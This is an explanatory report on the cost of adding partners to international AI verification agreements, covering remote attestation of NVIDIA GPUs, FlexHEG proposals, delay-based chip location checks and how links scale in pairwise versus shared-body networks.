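# Automated Hardware Attestation and the Cost of Adding Partners to AI Verification Agreements

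## Attestation, pairwise agreements and the cost of one more partner

In an AI verification agreement, states promise to limit or disclose some of their work on advanced artificial intelligence and let one another check that they are keeping the promise. The simplest version has two members. Suppose two leading AI powers agree not to train models above a certain size. Each sends inspectors to the other's large data centers and receives automatic reports from the chips inside them. A year later, a third state with several big data centers of its own asks to join. The founders and the newcomer then have to work out how to check each other and who will pay for it.

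The two founders have a good reason to admit a third state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board pointed out in *Verification of Frontier AI* that AI developers can get around some hardware checks by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. Either founder could therefore use a state outside the agreement to do the work it has promised not to do at home. The same reasoning applies to each later state. The members might keep making two-party agreements indefinitely if each new partner costs little to add, but high costs would give them a motive to set up a common inspectorate.

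A pairwise arrangement is an agreement under which two states check each other's AI chips without a third body. A partner is a state that joins one or more such arrangements. A shared body is an institution of any size that carries out verification tasks for all members.

### The setting in late 2026

No government has announced an agreement of this kind, but in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for the compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand*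 (2026). The one closest to verification says that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, which falls well short of states checking each other's chips. The plan also needs the United States and China on board, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

Those two governments talk about AI, but their announced terms do not cover verification. At a September summit in Washington they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with its next session due in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in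 military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same gathering Trump spoke against global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and other researchers, goes further than the governments have and examines what the two countries could and could not verify together.

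### Why agreements focus on chips

AI chips are processors designed for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run large models. Developers install thousands of them in data centers and connect them so that they work as one machine. This computing power, known as "compute", is one of three main inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rests much of its case on two claims, that AI cannot run without hardware and that states can place verifiable controls on a physical asset more easily than on data or algorithms. Data and algorithms can be copied and sent across a border unseen, while chips have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered. Chip supply is also concentrated enough that a verification scheme could start with the consent of rather few companies. The UN Scientific Advisory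 Board estimated that a single manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing mainly on chips rather than data centers, because a secret data center may be hard to find and advances in distributed training will let many separate data centers act as one. A verifier who knew about every large data center could still miss a large training run spread over small ones.

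Chips are an imperfect basis for verification. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, that better algorithms may drastically raise what a given amount of compute can do and that developers will be able to spread training across sites with little loss of efficiency. On those assumptions, verifiers have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Every partner then takes more work to verify, since a state with forty modest sites needs more checking than a state with two huge ones.

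### What inspectors and automated reports can each show

Inspectors can start without new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe teams that visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The obstacle is that the host has to let foreign officials into some of its most sensitive buildings.

Inspectors cannot easily learn what the chips have been doing. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, contrast this with nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a site's operators have enriched their uranium, and weapons need a much higher level than power stations do. Computations leave no comparable physical trace. Nuclear inspectors can also base their timetable on the "breakout time" a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one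 bomb. Nobody can yet predict AI progress well enough to calculate an equivalent, so nobody knows how often AI inspectors should visit.

Remote attestation is an automated, signed report that proves to a distant party which device a chip is and what software it started with. A chip can also help establish its location by answering timed queries from servers around the world. Nobody has to enter the building, and Scher and Thiergart note that such a scheme might reveal only a chip's general location, which a wary host may prefer to a camera. The weak point is the chip's private signing key. An attacker who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not, so Scher and Thiergart expect the method to need better protection against tampering than chips had when they wrote. More ambitious hardware has been proposed that would report on the computation itself, such as how much computing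 went into a training run.

A chip's report is evidence about that chip only. If a smuggler diverts a chip before anyone registers it, that chip sends no reports, and a verifier checking valid signatures from other chips would not notice. Verification also requires completeness, the assurance that the reports cover all relevant chips and all the work those chips do. Much of that assurance has to come from inspectors and supply-chain records.

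Attestation reports also don't end the need for on-site inspectors. Harack and colleagues consider sealing chips into "pods" of dozens to hundreds, which a verifier would examine once and then monitor remotely. But AI chips often develop faults, and operators want to replace them quickly. Each replacement opens the seal, so the verifier would want an inspector present. They call for more work on how much this would slow a data center down. These inspections would be a recurring cost in every state that joins.

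### The next pair and the next member

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. In a verification network, the unit can be a pair or a member, and the marginal cost differs greatly depending on which is used.

The marginal cost of a pair is what two states spend to set up and run one more pairwise arrangement. The marginal cost of a member is what all the members, including the newcomer, spend when one more state joins. If the third state in the opening example signs with both founders, its membership costs as much as two pairs. If a state joins 22 others that all check each other, its membership costs as much as 22 pairs. So a claim that hardware makes "one more partner" cheap can be true of a pair but badly misleading about a member. The cost of a member depends largely on how the members connect, and three shapes cover most of the possibilities.

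In a full mesh, every member has a pairwise arrangement with every other. Each of the n members has n − 1 partners, but n(n − 1) counts every arrangement twice, once for each partner, so the total is n(n − 1)/2.

In a hub-and-spoke network, one or two powers have arrangements with many states that have none with each other. If two powers have an arrangement with each other and each has one with every one of m other states, there are 2m + 1 arrangements in total.

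With a shared body, each member deals only with the institution, and n members need n links.

| Network | Links | With 3 states | With 4 states | With 22 states | Links added by a 23rd state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | n(n − 1)/2 | 3 | 6 | 231 | 22 |
| Hub-and-spoke, two powers and m others | 2m + 1 | 3 | 5 | 41 | 2 |
| Shared body | n | 3 | 4 | 22 | 1 |

With three states, all of these plans require the same number of links, so the founders in the example would notice a difference only when a fourth state joined. By 22 states, the full mesh has more than ten times as many links as the shared body. If members of that mesh insisted on watching each other's repairs, 21 foreign inspectors could claim the right to attend the replacement of a single faulty chip.

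The burden also falls unevenly. When a state joins a full mesh of 22, each existing member takes on one new arrangement and the newcomer takes on 22. Existing members may honestly report that enlargement is easy while a small applicant finds it unmanageable. Hub-and-spoke spares the applicant this burden, but the twenty smaller states then have no arrangements with one another, so each must rely on the two powers to learn about the other nineteen.

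These counts treat every link as equal, but an arrangement between two states with a few thousand chips each would be much smaller than one between the United States and China. The full mesh is best read as an upper bound, because many of the 231 pairs might never make an arrangement. Scher and Thiergart add that concentrating AI compute in few countries, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

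### The argument that cheap checking makes institutions unnecessary

If attestation makes each link cheap enough, 231 of them may be no great burden, and states could keep adding partners without ever founding an inspectorate. Set out as numbered premises, the last of which draws the conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The cost of checking grows with the number of pairs of states that check each other.
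2. Attestation turns most of that cost into a one-time cost, which states pay when they develop the system and do not pay again for each new pair.
3. Saving on the cost of checking is the main reason for states to create a shared body.
4. So growth in membership need not produce one.

Linking 22 states in pairs takes 231 links, while linking each of them to a shared body takes only 22. Avoiding the other 209 links can save enough to pay for a headquarters and a staff if links are expensive, but it saves hardly anything if they cost next to nothing.

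This argument is a composite. Several authors supply parts of it, and none of them states the whole.

Premise 1 is mostly arithmetic, and it matters most in a full mesh, where the number of pairs grows fastest. Harack and colleagues come closest to advocating it. They consider institutions particularly valuable for agreements with complicated cooperative protocols among three or more states, but they are concerned with the complexity of the procedures and do not count pairs. Scher and Thiergart say their survey can be read as an answer to how the United States and China would verify a bilateral deal, and that framing leaves out a third member.

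Premise 2 has more support, but all of it is partial. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists one advantage of hardware mechanisms as not depending on an auditor's capacity to oversee a growing number of AI uses. Harack and colleagues sketch a system that a state could build once and then use to demonstrate compliance with global, regional and domestic rules, though they concede that no known system yet meets the ideal behind it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a three-year research program of around $30 million to develop chip-level verification on open specifications. That would be a one-time cost, the same for one pair as for 231, but it would pay only for a demonstration that industry could take up. Equipping the world's data centers would cost extra. None of these sources shows that the remaining cost per partner is small. The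 experts whose estimates the UN board collected also disagree about whether the hardware is feasible between states. Their estimates range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to total impossibility.

None of these authors defends premise 3, though the argument depends heavily on it. States may found institutions for reasons that have little to do with the cost of inspection, such as settling disputes over what the evidence means.

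Harack and colleagues say an international institution "may also not be needed", depending on the agreement, but they don't take a side. The UN board finds hardware especially attractive where rivals cannot identify a third party they all trust, which is some encouragement for states that would rather do without one. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse are enthusiastic about hardware but still see a possible role for an international body. They favor the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that verifies or enforces agreed rules on an AI chip. Somebody has to approve changes to those rules, and they suggest a quorum of authorized parties, perhaps representatives appointed to a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. Such a body would still have to approve rule changes even if checking cost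 nothing.

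## Checking a chip's identity and software from a distance

The argument that adding partners costs little depends on states being able to set up attestation once and reuse it for every new pair. Commercial AI chips already support attestation, so anyone can go through an exchange step by step to see how much a second state would have to repeat.

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, sells attestation as part of "confidential computing", a set of features that prevent the operator of a rented machine from reading or altering the software a customer runs on it. It brought these features to its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, with the H100 and kept them in the next generation, Blackwell.

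The standard names for the parties come from an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device. A reference value provider supplies the values that the evidence should match, and the verifier's owner decides what to accept. In a pairwise arrangement, the attester is a chip in the host state. An agency of the other state would run the verifier and set its policy, and that state's government would be the relying party. NVIDIA endorses its own chips and provides the reference values for their firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

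### One exchange, from the factory to the decision

The exchange depends on the Device Identity Key, a secret that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the H100 uses it. The key is unique and permanent, and only a security processor inside the chip can access it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature made with the secret key, but not to make one. NVIDIA issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

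The chip signs its reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its identity key. As the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of firmware it loads. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different number. These hashes are called measurements. The chip derives the attestation key from its built-in secret and some of the measurements, so a chip that started with different firmware would have a different attestation key. The chip then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

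The verifier now sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The chip includes the nonce in its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key. Without the nonce, a host could save a good report, load forbidden firmware and keep sending the old report. On the H100, the report contains the version numbers of the driver and firmware, along with 64 records that each hold the hash of one component.

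To trust a signature, the verifier must know whose key made it. For the H100, a chain of five certificates establishes this. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, an NVIDIA authority signs the identity key's certificate, and two more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. No higher certificate authenticates the root, so the verifier must already have a copy it trusts. NVIDIA's verification software replaces the root certificate sent by the machine with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The software completes these checks before it requests the report.

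The verifier then reads the version numbers in the report and downloads the matching list of expected hashes, which NVIDIA has signed. If any measurement differs from the permitted values, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the other results a verifier receives, including whether the nonce matched and whether debugging is enabled on the chip.

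The verifier's policy determines what happens after the checks. A cloud customer can withhold its data until the checks succeed. States checking each other's chips have nothing similar to withhold, so a failed check would only give them grounds for a complaint. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only logs the results and nobody reads them.

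The GPU's report also covers only the GPU. The programs that give it work run on an ordinary processor, or CPU, and NVIDIA's system needs an Intel or AMD CPU with its own confidential-computing features. The CPU sets up a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the operator cannot read, and signs a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current arrangement on Blackwell, in which the verifier checks an Intel report and an NVIDIA report together and the system encrypts traffic between its GPUs. A state checking such a machine needs root certificates and reference values from two companies.

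### What a second verifier has to obtain

Suppose one of the founders already checks the other's chips in this way, and the third state now wants to check them too. It could verify the signatures on the first founder's reports, but it would have no independent way to tell when the founder chose the nonce, and so no way to tell whether the reports were fresh. It has to send its own nonces and get its own reports. For that it needs the following:

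| Item | Source | Work for the second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificates | Chip vendors | Copy once and confirm that they are genuine |
| Reference values for firmware | Chip vendors | Download for each new version |
| Revocation data | Chip vendors | Keep up to date, on the vendors' terms |
| Reference values for the host's software | Host or its AI developers | Negotiate, and examine the software |
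| List of the chips to check | Host | Negotiate |
| Acceptance policy | Second verifier | Copy or write, then agree with the host |
| Permission and a network connection | Host | Negotiate |

The root certificates and firmware values are files that any number of verifiers can copy, so providing them is largely a one-time cost. Revocation data is nearly as easy to copy but goes out of date. A verifier relying on last month's data would accept a chip whose certificate NVIDIA revoked last week, so it needs continuing access to the vendor's service.

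NVIDIA announced that it would require a registered key for that access from August 2025 and would slow down requests to its attestation services without one. Its product terms also require a paid license for commercial use, while development use is free (NVIDIA, 2026). Those terms are written for businesses, so a government checking compliance with an agreement would have to ask whether its use counts as commercial or development. The administrative work is small, but every verifying state has to do it with a company that may be based in a rival state.

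NVIDIA cannot supply the expected hash of the host's software. NVIDIA's deployment checklist, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, makes the model provider and the platform owner responsible for the virtual machine's contents. The second verifier must get that hash from the parties it is checking, or from the first verifier if the host agrees.

The list of chips is necessary because a certificate shows only that a chip is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues compare this with a company that admits only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Similarly, a valid report from an H100 does not show that the H100 belongs to the data center under inspection.

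When a new partner joins, getting the host's permission may be harder than making the technical connection. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that an outside auditor can request and check reports in much the same way as an ordinary customer, so a company could let a treaty auditor query all its deployments. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation reports reveal a great deal about a device's internal state, and that attackers can exploit a device they know runs weak firmware. A host that has accepted this exposure to one rival has to decide again for each new partner.

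The second verifier could copy the first one's acceptance policy, but it may not want to. One likely dispute is over how quickly a host must install security updates. Gloria Z argues that once a vendor patches a vulnerability, verifiers should immediately treat machines on the old version as insecure. A host halfway through a long training run might want several weeks to update. If one partner allows a month and another allows a day, the host has to update within a day to satisfy both.

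The partners also have to agree on what a failed check means. The Trusted Computing Group worries that faulty attestation could wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. If one check in a thousand failed by mistake, a host with 100,000 chips would face 100 false alarms each time a partner checked them all, and every partner would want an explanation.

Sending the reports themselves should take few resources. If 22 partners each queried 100,000 chips once a day, the host would produce 2.2 million reports, but each chip would sign only 22. Birkholz and colleagues describe a way to reduce even that number. A distributor periodically sends out an identifier that many devices and verifiers can use in place of separate nonces. One report could then serve all 22 partners, provided they trusted the same distributor, which would be a very small shared body.

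Software for this kind of mutual checking already exists. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes one such component, part of a system for training models jointly across organizations. Each participant generates its own attestation token, collects the others' tokens and checks them against security policies. The component works on the H100 and Blackwell, among other platforms.

### Running a verifier or relying on the vendor's

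A state can use NVIDIA's remote service instead of running the checking software itself. The service receives a GPU's evidence, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates this service highest for security and lowest for both operational complexity and local control. Those ratings make sense for a business that already trusts NVIDIA, but a state checking its rival would have to rely on the verdict of a company that answers to the supplier state. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service adds that the company collects callers' IP addresses and the GPUs' unique identities, so it would hold at least a temporary record of who was checking which chips.

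A state can instead run a local verifier and make the comparison on its own computers, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the software still fetches reference values and revocation data from the company. Hiring another firm may not remove the dependence on NVIDIA either. Intel's attestation service forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA when a customer asks it to check an NVIDIA GPU together with an Intel CPU, so the customer gets no result if NVIDIA's service is down.

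Trust Outpost is the most self-sufficient of NVIDIA's options. It stores reference and revocation data on the customer's premises and can serve isolated networks. But access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, and the stored revocation data is only as recent as the last update.

Independence therefore costs more, but the cost does not grow with the number of pairs, because a state can use the same verifier for every partner's chips. If 22 states all paired with one another, they would need 22 verifiers for their 231 arrangements. This is some of the best support for the claim that attestation makes additional pairs cheap. The remaining work for each pair is agreeing on software, chip lists, policies and access.

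A new partner could avoid running a verifier by accepting someone else's results. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a border officer accepts a passport without checking the documents behind it. An existing verifier examines a chip and signs the result, which the host can then show to any number of relying parties, who need to trust only the verifier. In the three-state example, the newcomer would have to believe one founder's account of the other founder's chips. It would save money but lose the independent check that was the reason for a pairwise arrangement.

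### What a valid report leaves open

When every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a genuine chip signed a fresh report containing the expected hashes, but not whether the software complies with the agreement. A program that reports half the true amount of training computation has a hash, just as an accurate one does. The Trusted Computing Group makes the same point about cloud computing, where a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. If a state forces a provider to install compromised software, customers who see only an unexplained hash learn nothing from it.

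Reproducible builds are the usual remedy. The developer gives the auditor the program's human-readable source code and fixes the exact version of every tool and library used to build it. The auditor reads the code to see whether it follows the agreed rules, then builds the program independently, computes its hash and compares it with the measurement in the attestation report. A match shows that the chip started with the program built from the code the auditor read.

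Only the last comparison is automatic. Someone competent has to read the code, and then the changes whenever the host updates it. A single audit could serve all partners if they trusted the auditor, much as the Trusted Computing Group proposes for cloud customers. Partners who trust nobody else would each have to read the code themselves. Many programs also vary in some details from one build to the next, and Gloria Z says full reproducibility is not yet normal practice. A common substitute is to let a trusted service such as GitHub Actions build the program and sign a record of how it did so. GitHub is an American company, which may rule it out for an agreement that includes China. AI developers also keep much of their software secret, and they would have to show some of it to an auditor.

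A second weakness is that measurements can miss things that matter. On NVIDIA's developer forum, someone studying the H100 reported that the GPU's attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of its kernel driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip. A reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. The CPU's report has to cover the driver, so a verifier that checked only the GPU's report could accept a machine running altered software.

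The measurement also has to cover the start-up options and environment variables that affect a program's behavior, which are just as easy to overlook. Otherwise a host could run the exact program the auditor approved, but with its logging turned off. Gloria Z cites the security firm Trail of Bits, whose audit of WhatsApp's private AI system put heavy emphasis on incomplete measurements.

Even complete measurements may be long out of date. Once a confidential virtual machine is running, an attacker who takes over its kernel, the core of its operating system, could replace programs or change settings without altering the start-up hashes. More frequent checks do not necessarily reveal this. A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have measured the values long before it signed them. The machine's state can also change just after it sends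 a report.

Developers can narrow this gap. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, measures a small program that runs first, enforces a fixed configuration and collects the GPUs' reports before adding the outcome to the signed report. Gloria Z also recommends removing whatever the machine does not need, such as remote login, so that an attacker has fewer ways to change it. Both measures make later tampering harder, but the verifier still has to infer what happened during a run from how the machine started.

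Even if the software is sound, two larger problems remain. A host can do other, unreported work, and it has physical access to the chips.

### FlexHEG and what exists today

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a system for checking the computation itself. Data and instructions would pass through a security processor, called the guarantee processor, on their way to and from the AI chip, so that it could examine what the chip was doing. Guarantee processors on different chips could exchange authenticated messages and combine their records to support a claim that a training run used fewer than an agreed number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the actual number or the model's design.

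If someone tried to open the enclosure around the two processors, the device would erase its signing keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider disabling the chip unnecessary for verification, which only requires that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. They would require it for promises about future use, since a state could otherwise break open the device and keep using the chip without following the rules.

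The designs would also be open for every party to inspect, unlike those of current products. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct NVIDIA's system from patents, published code and intercepted messages between its components. They could not determine from public sources exactly how two of the chip's internal processors divide the security work. They also found 1,042 register fields, small units of control data, that a host could still read as non-zero values in confidential mode, and called on NVIDIA to explain what these fields do. A state relying on the chips to expose a rival's cheating has more reason to object to this secrecy than a company renting GPUs.

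NVIDIA's attestation is on sale and in use, whereas FlexHEG is still at the research stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use externally, which is far short of examining its data and instructions. Their list of future projects in April 2025 still included the tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, software to record a chip's computations accurately, and software to check those computations against the rules. As far as is publicly known, nobody had demonstrated a complete FlexHEG device by December 2026. Gloria Z judged in June that confidential virtual machines were closer to production than other hardware-based approaches.

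Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the major data centers then being planned. Their own estimates suggest this would be difficult for a version built into new AI chips. They estimate that it would take one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the transition would therefore finish between 2030 and 2034. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to detach. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and limited to checking simpler rules.

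## Checking where the chips are

A successful attestation report identifies the chip that signed it but not the chip's location. A host could register 10,000 chips at a site that inspectors have visited and later ship half of them to a country outside the agreement, and those chips would still sign valid reports. The verifier needs separate evidence of location to detect the move without sending someone to count the racks.

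Satellite positioning is precise to roughly 3 to 100 meters, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). But a satellite receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust equipment the host controls, and cheap transmitters can imitate the satellites. The signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data center, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

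Network addresses are easier to collect, since every machine on the internet has one and databases match them to places. They are also easy to disguise, because a machine can appear to be in another country by sending its traffic through a relay there. IAPS considers both kinds of evidence good enough for checking an owner who is very worried about getting caught, but not one with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat, and a state that fears losing an AI race has that incentive.

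### From a delay to a distance

In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. The host can lengthen the delay by routing the traffic through a relay or holding the reply back, which makes the chip seem farther from the landmark than it is. However, the host has great difficulty making the chip seem nearer.

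The speed of light sets the limit. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about two-thirds of that, 200 km, in the glass of an optical fiber. The message has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip is at most:

d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t km

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. This limit holds even if the signal travels faster in one direction than the other, because it still covers the distance twice. The time the chip spends computing its signature is part of the round trip, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

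An unsigned technical memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out a working procedure for this. The operator first rents servers whose positions it can confirm, near where the chips should be and more densely along sensitive borders. It prefers data centers with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers, since a cloud company's private network can add delay.

The operator then calibrates the landmarks, because real traffic is slower than light in a straight fiber. Cables bend around mountains, and network equipment queues messages. The landmarks send messages to one another, and the operator plots the known distances between them against the delays. The memo borrows its method from BFT-PoLoc, a system that Sheng and colleagues described in 2024, which draws a curve above about 95% of the observed distances. The curve sets the greatest distance the operator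 will accept for each delay, which is shorter than the light-speed limit.

The chip's owner has to open the site's firewall to the landmarks. The chip proves its identity with the key installed at the factory. Most AI chips cannot run an internet connection themselves, so a CPU passes the messages along. The CPU must only relay signatures and never hold the chip's key, because otherwise a CPU in one country could answer for a chip in another.

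The first landmark the chip reaches passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location. Each of these times several replies from the chip, typically 20, and keeps the shortest time, because network traffic delayed that reply least. The shortest time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark, which the operator can draw as a circle around the landmark. If these maximum distances are correct, the chip lies where all the circles overlap. The operator repeats the measurements over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist, because a network fault can slow the replies for an afternoon.

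### An example near a border

Suppose a border runs north to south and a host declares a data center 100 km west of it. One landmark stands 200 km due north of the data center, another 200 km due south, and a third 150 km due west. Calibration in this region has given a limit of 70 km per millisecond of round-trip time, below the 100 km that light in fiber would allow.

| Landmark | Distance to the border | Shortest round trip | Light-speed limit | Calibrated limit |
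|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 km | 3.1 ms | 310 km | 217 km |
| South | 100 km | 3.1 ms | 310 km | 217 km |
| West | 250 km | 3.0 ms | 300 km | 210 km |

With the light-speed limits, the three circles overlap as far as 50 km beyond the border, so the chip could be in the neighboring country. The overlap stops 40 km short of the border when the calibrated limits are used instead. The west circle alone stops 40 km short, and the north and south circles together stop 16 km short. The north circle alone would not rule out the neighboring country, because it reaches 117 km past the border.

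If a smuggler had taken the chip 300 km beyond the border, it would be 550 km from the west landmark, and no reply over fiber could arrive in less than 5.5 ms. The verifier would then have no proof that the chip was in the host state, or that it had left, since a congested line could cause the same delay. The method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply is only a reason to investigate further.

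The calibrated limits are useful here because they are tighter, but they can be wrong. During calibration, about one pair of landmarks in twenty was farther apart than the curve allowed. If the errors at three landmarks were independent, at least one of the three limits would be too small about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Timing more chips in the same building would not help much, because they share the same lines. For sites this close to a border, the memo suggests adding more landmarks or combining the delays with authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, which are harder to fake than GPS but would require the host to install antennas.

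### How accurate the method is

IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. Its memo cites two academic tests near the more precise end of that range. In *VerLoc*, Kohls and Diaz (2022) sampled 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes and located machines in Europe with a median error under 100 km. Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

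Both tests located ordinary internet nodes. Transformer also mentions a successful demonstration on an AI chip, NVIDIA's H100, using Google cloud servers as landmarks, but gives no accuracy figures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for making location checks compulsory, claims precision of about 50 miles (80 km). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, gives a best-case precision of about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

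An error of 100 km matters much more in Johor, a Malaysian state with many new data centers just across a narrow strait from Singapore, than it does in Kansas. If only one of those two countries joined an agreement, verifiers might never be able to tell from delays alone which side of the strait a chip was on.

Even at their best, location checks cannot identify a building. If a host moved chips from an inspected site to a secret one 15 km away, the landmarks would probably not detect the move. Location checks can therefore help verify a promise about what happens within a country, but verifying a promise about a particular data center still requires cameras or inspectors.

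The published tests also come from places with dense, fairly open networks. The memo warns that China's internet filtering and hierarchical network could lengthen delays or send traffic along unexpected routes. It doesn't treat this as a problem for export controls, which only require proof that chips are still in permitted countries, but an agreement between the United States and China would need good measurements inside China. A data center deep in the interior would be easier to check, since it may be so far from any border that locating it to within several hundred kilometers is enough.

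The sources disagree somewhat about determined cheats. According to the memo, sophisticated attacks would probably be costly and leave traces that other network evidence could reveal. IAPS thinks moderately and highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the results, but that a central registry of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries other than states. The registry would therefore offer much less reassurance in a verification agreement, where every host is a state.

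### Whose landmarks a new partner can use

When the third state joins the two founders, their chips can sign replies to its landmarks without any changes, and 20 more replies are a trivial load. The newcomer will find it harder to get landmarks it can trust. A false position or a false clock at a landmark gives a false distance, and if the newcomer rents a server on a founder's territory, that founder's police can enter the building and tamper with the server. The newcomer could put its servers in a neighboring country instead, but the longer distances would give looser limits on where a chip could be.

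The number of landmark servers needed depends heavily on whether states trust each other enough to share them. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that covering the world's major data centers would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers. If 22 states shared one such network, a 23rd would add only the few servers needed near its own data centers. If each of the 22 insisted on its own network, they would need 2,200 to 11,000 servers in total, and the 23rd would have to build another 100 to 500.

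Small private networks would also be harder to calibrate, because the relationship between delay and distance is estimated from pairs of landmarks. A network of 450 landmarks has about 101,000 pairs, but one with ten landmarks has only 45.

Rivals might share a network if it could tolerate some dishonest members. Computer scientists call a system Byzantine fault-tolerant if it keeps working when some participants give false answers. BFT-PoLoc (Byzantine Fortified Trigonometric Proof of Location) has this property. Its landmarks sign and exchange their distance estimates, which the system combines into a probable region instead of a single point. According to the memo, the result stays accurate even when an adversary has compromised some of the landmarks, but the memo does not specify what fraction.

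To tolerate one lying landmark operator in the border example, the verifier should accept the host's claim only if the measurements still prove it after any one landmark is removed. The honest host passes this test, because the north and south circles stop short of the border without the west one, and the west circle does so on its own. The most dangerous lie is a delay that is too short. If the chip had left the country and the operator of the west landmark falsely reported 3.0 ms, the honest landmarks would report long delays, which give large circles that would not contradict the lie. The claim would still fail the test, because the remaining measurements would not prove it once the west landmark was removed. Tolerating two lying operators would take more landmarks, since the proof would have to hold after any two were removed.

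Sharing landmarks achieves very little when the only members are two rival states. Each has to allow for the possibility that all of the other's landmarks are giving false readings, and once it excludes them it has only its own. A third state that joins is in a better position because it can check each founder's chips with the other founder's landmarks, and neither founder wants to cover for its rival. A hostile founder could still exaggerate the delays to cast suspicion on the other, but the newcomer could test for that with a few servers of its own.

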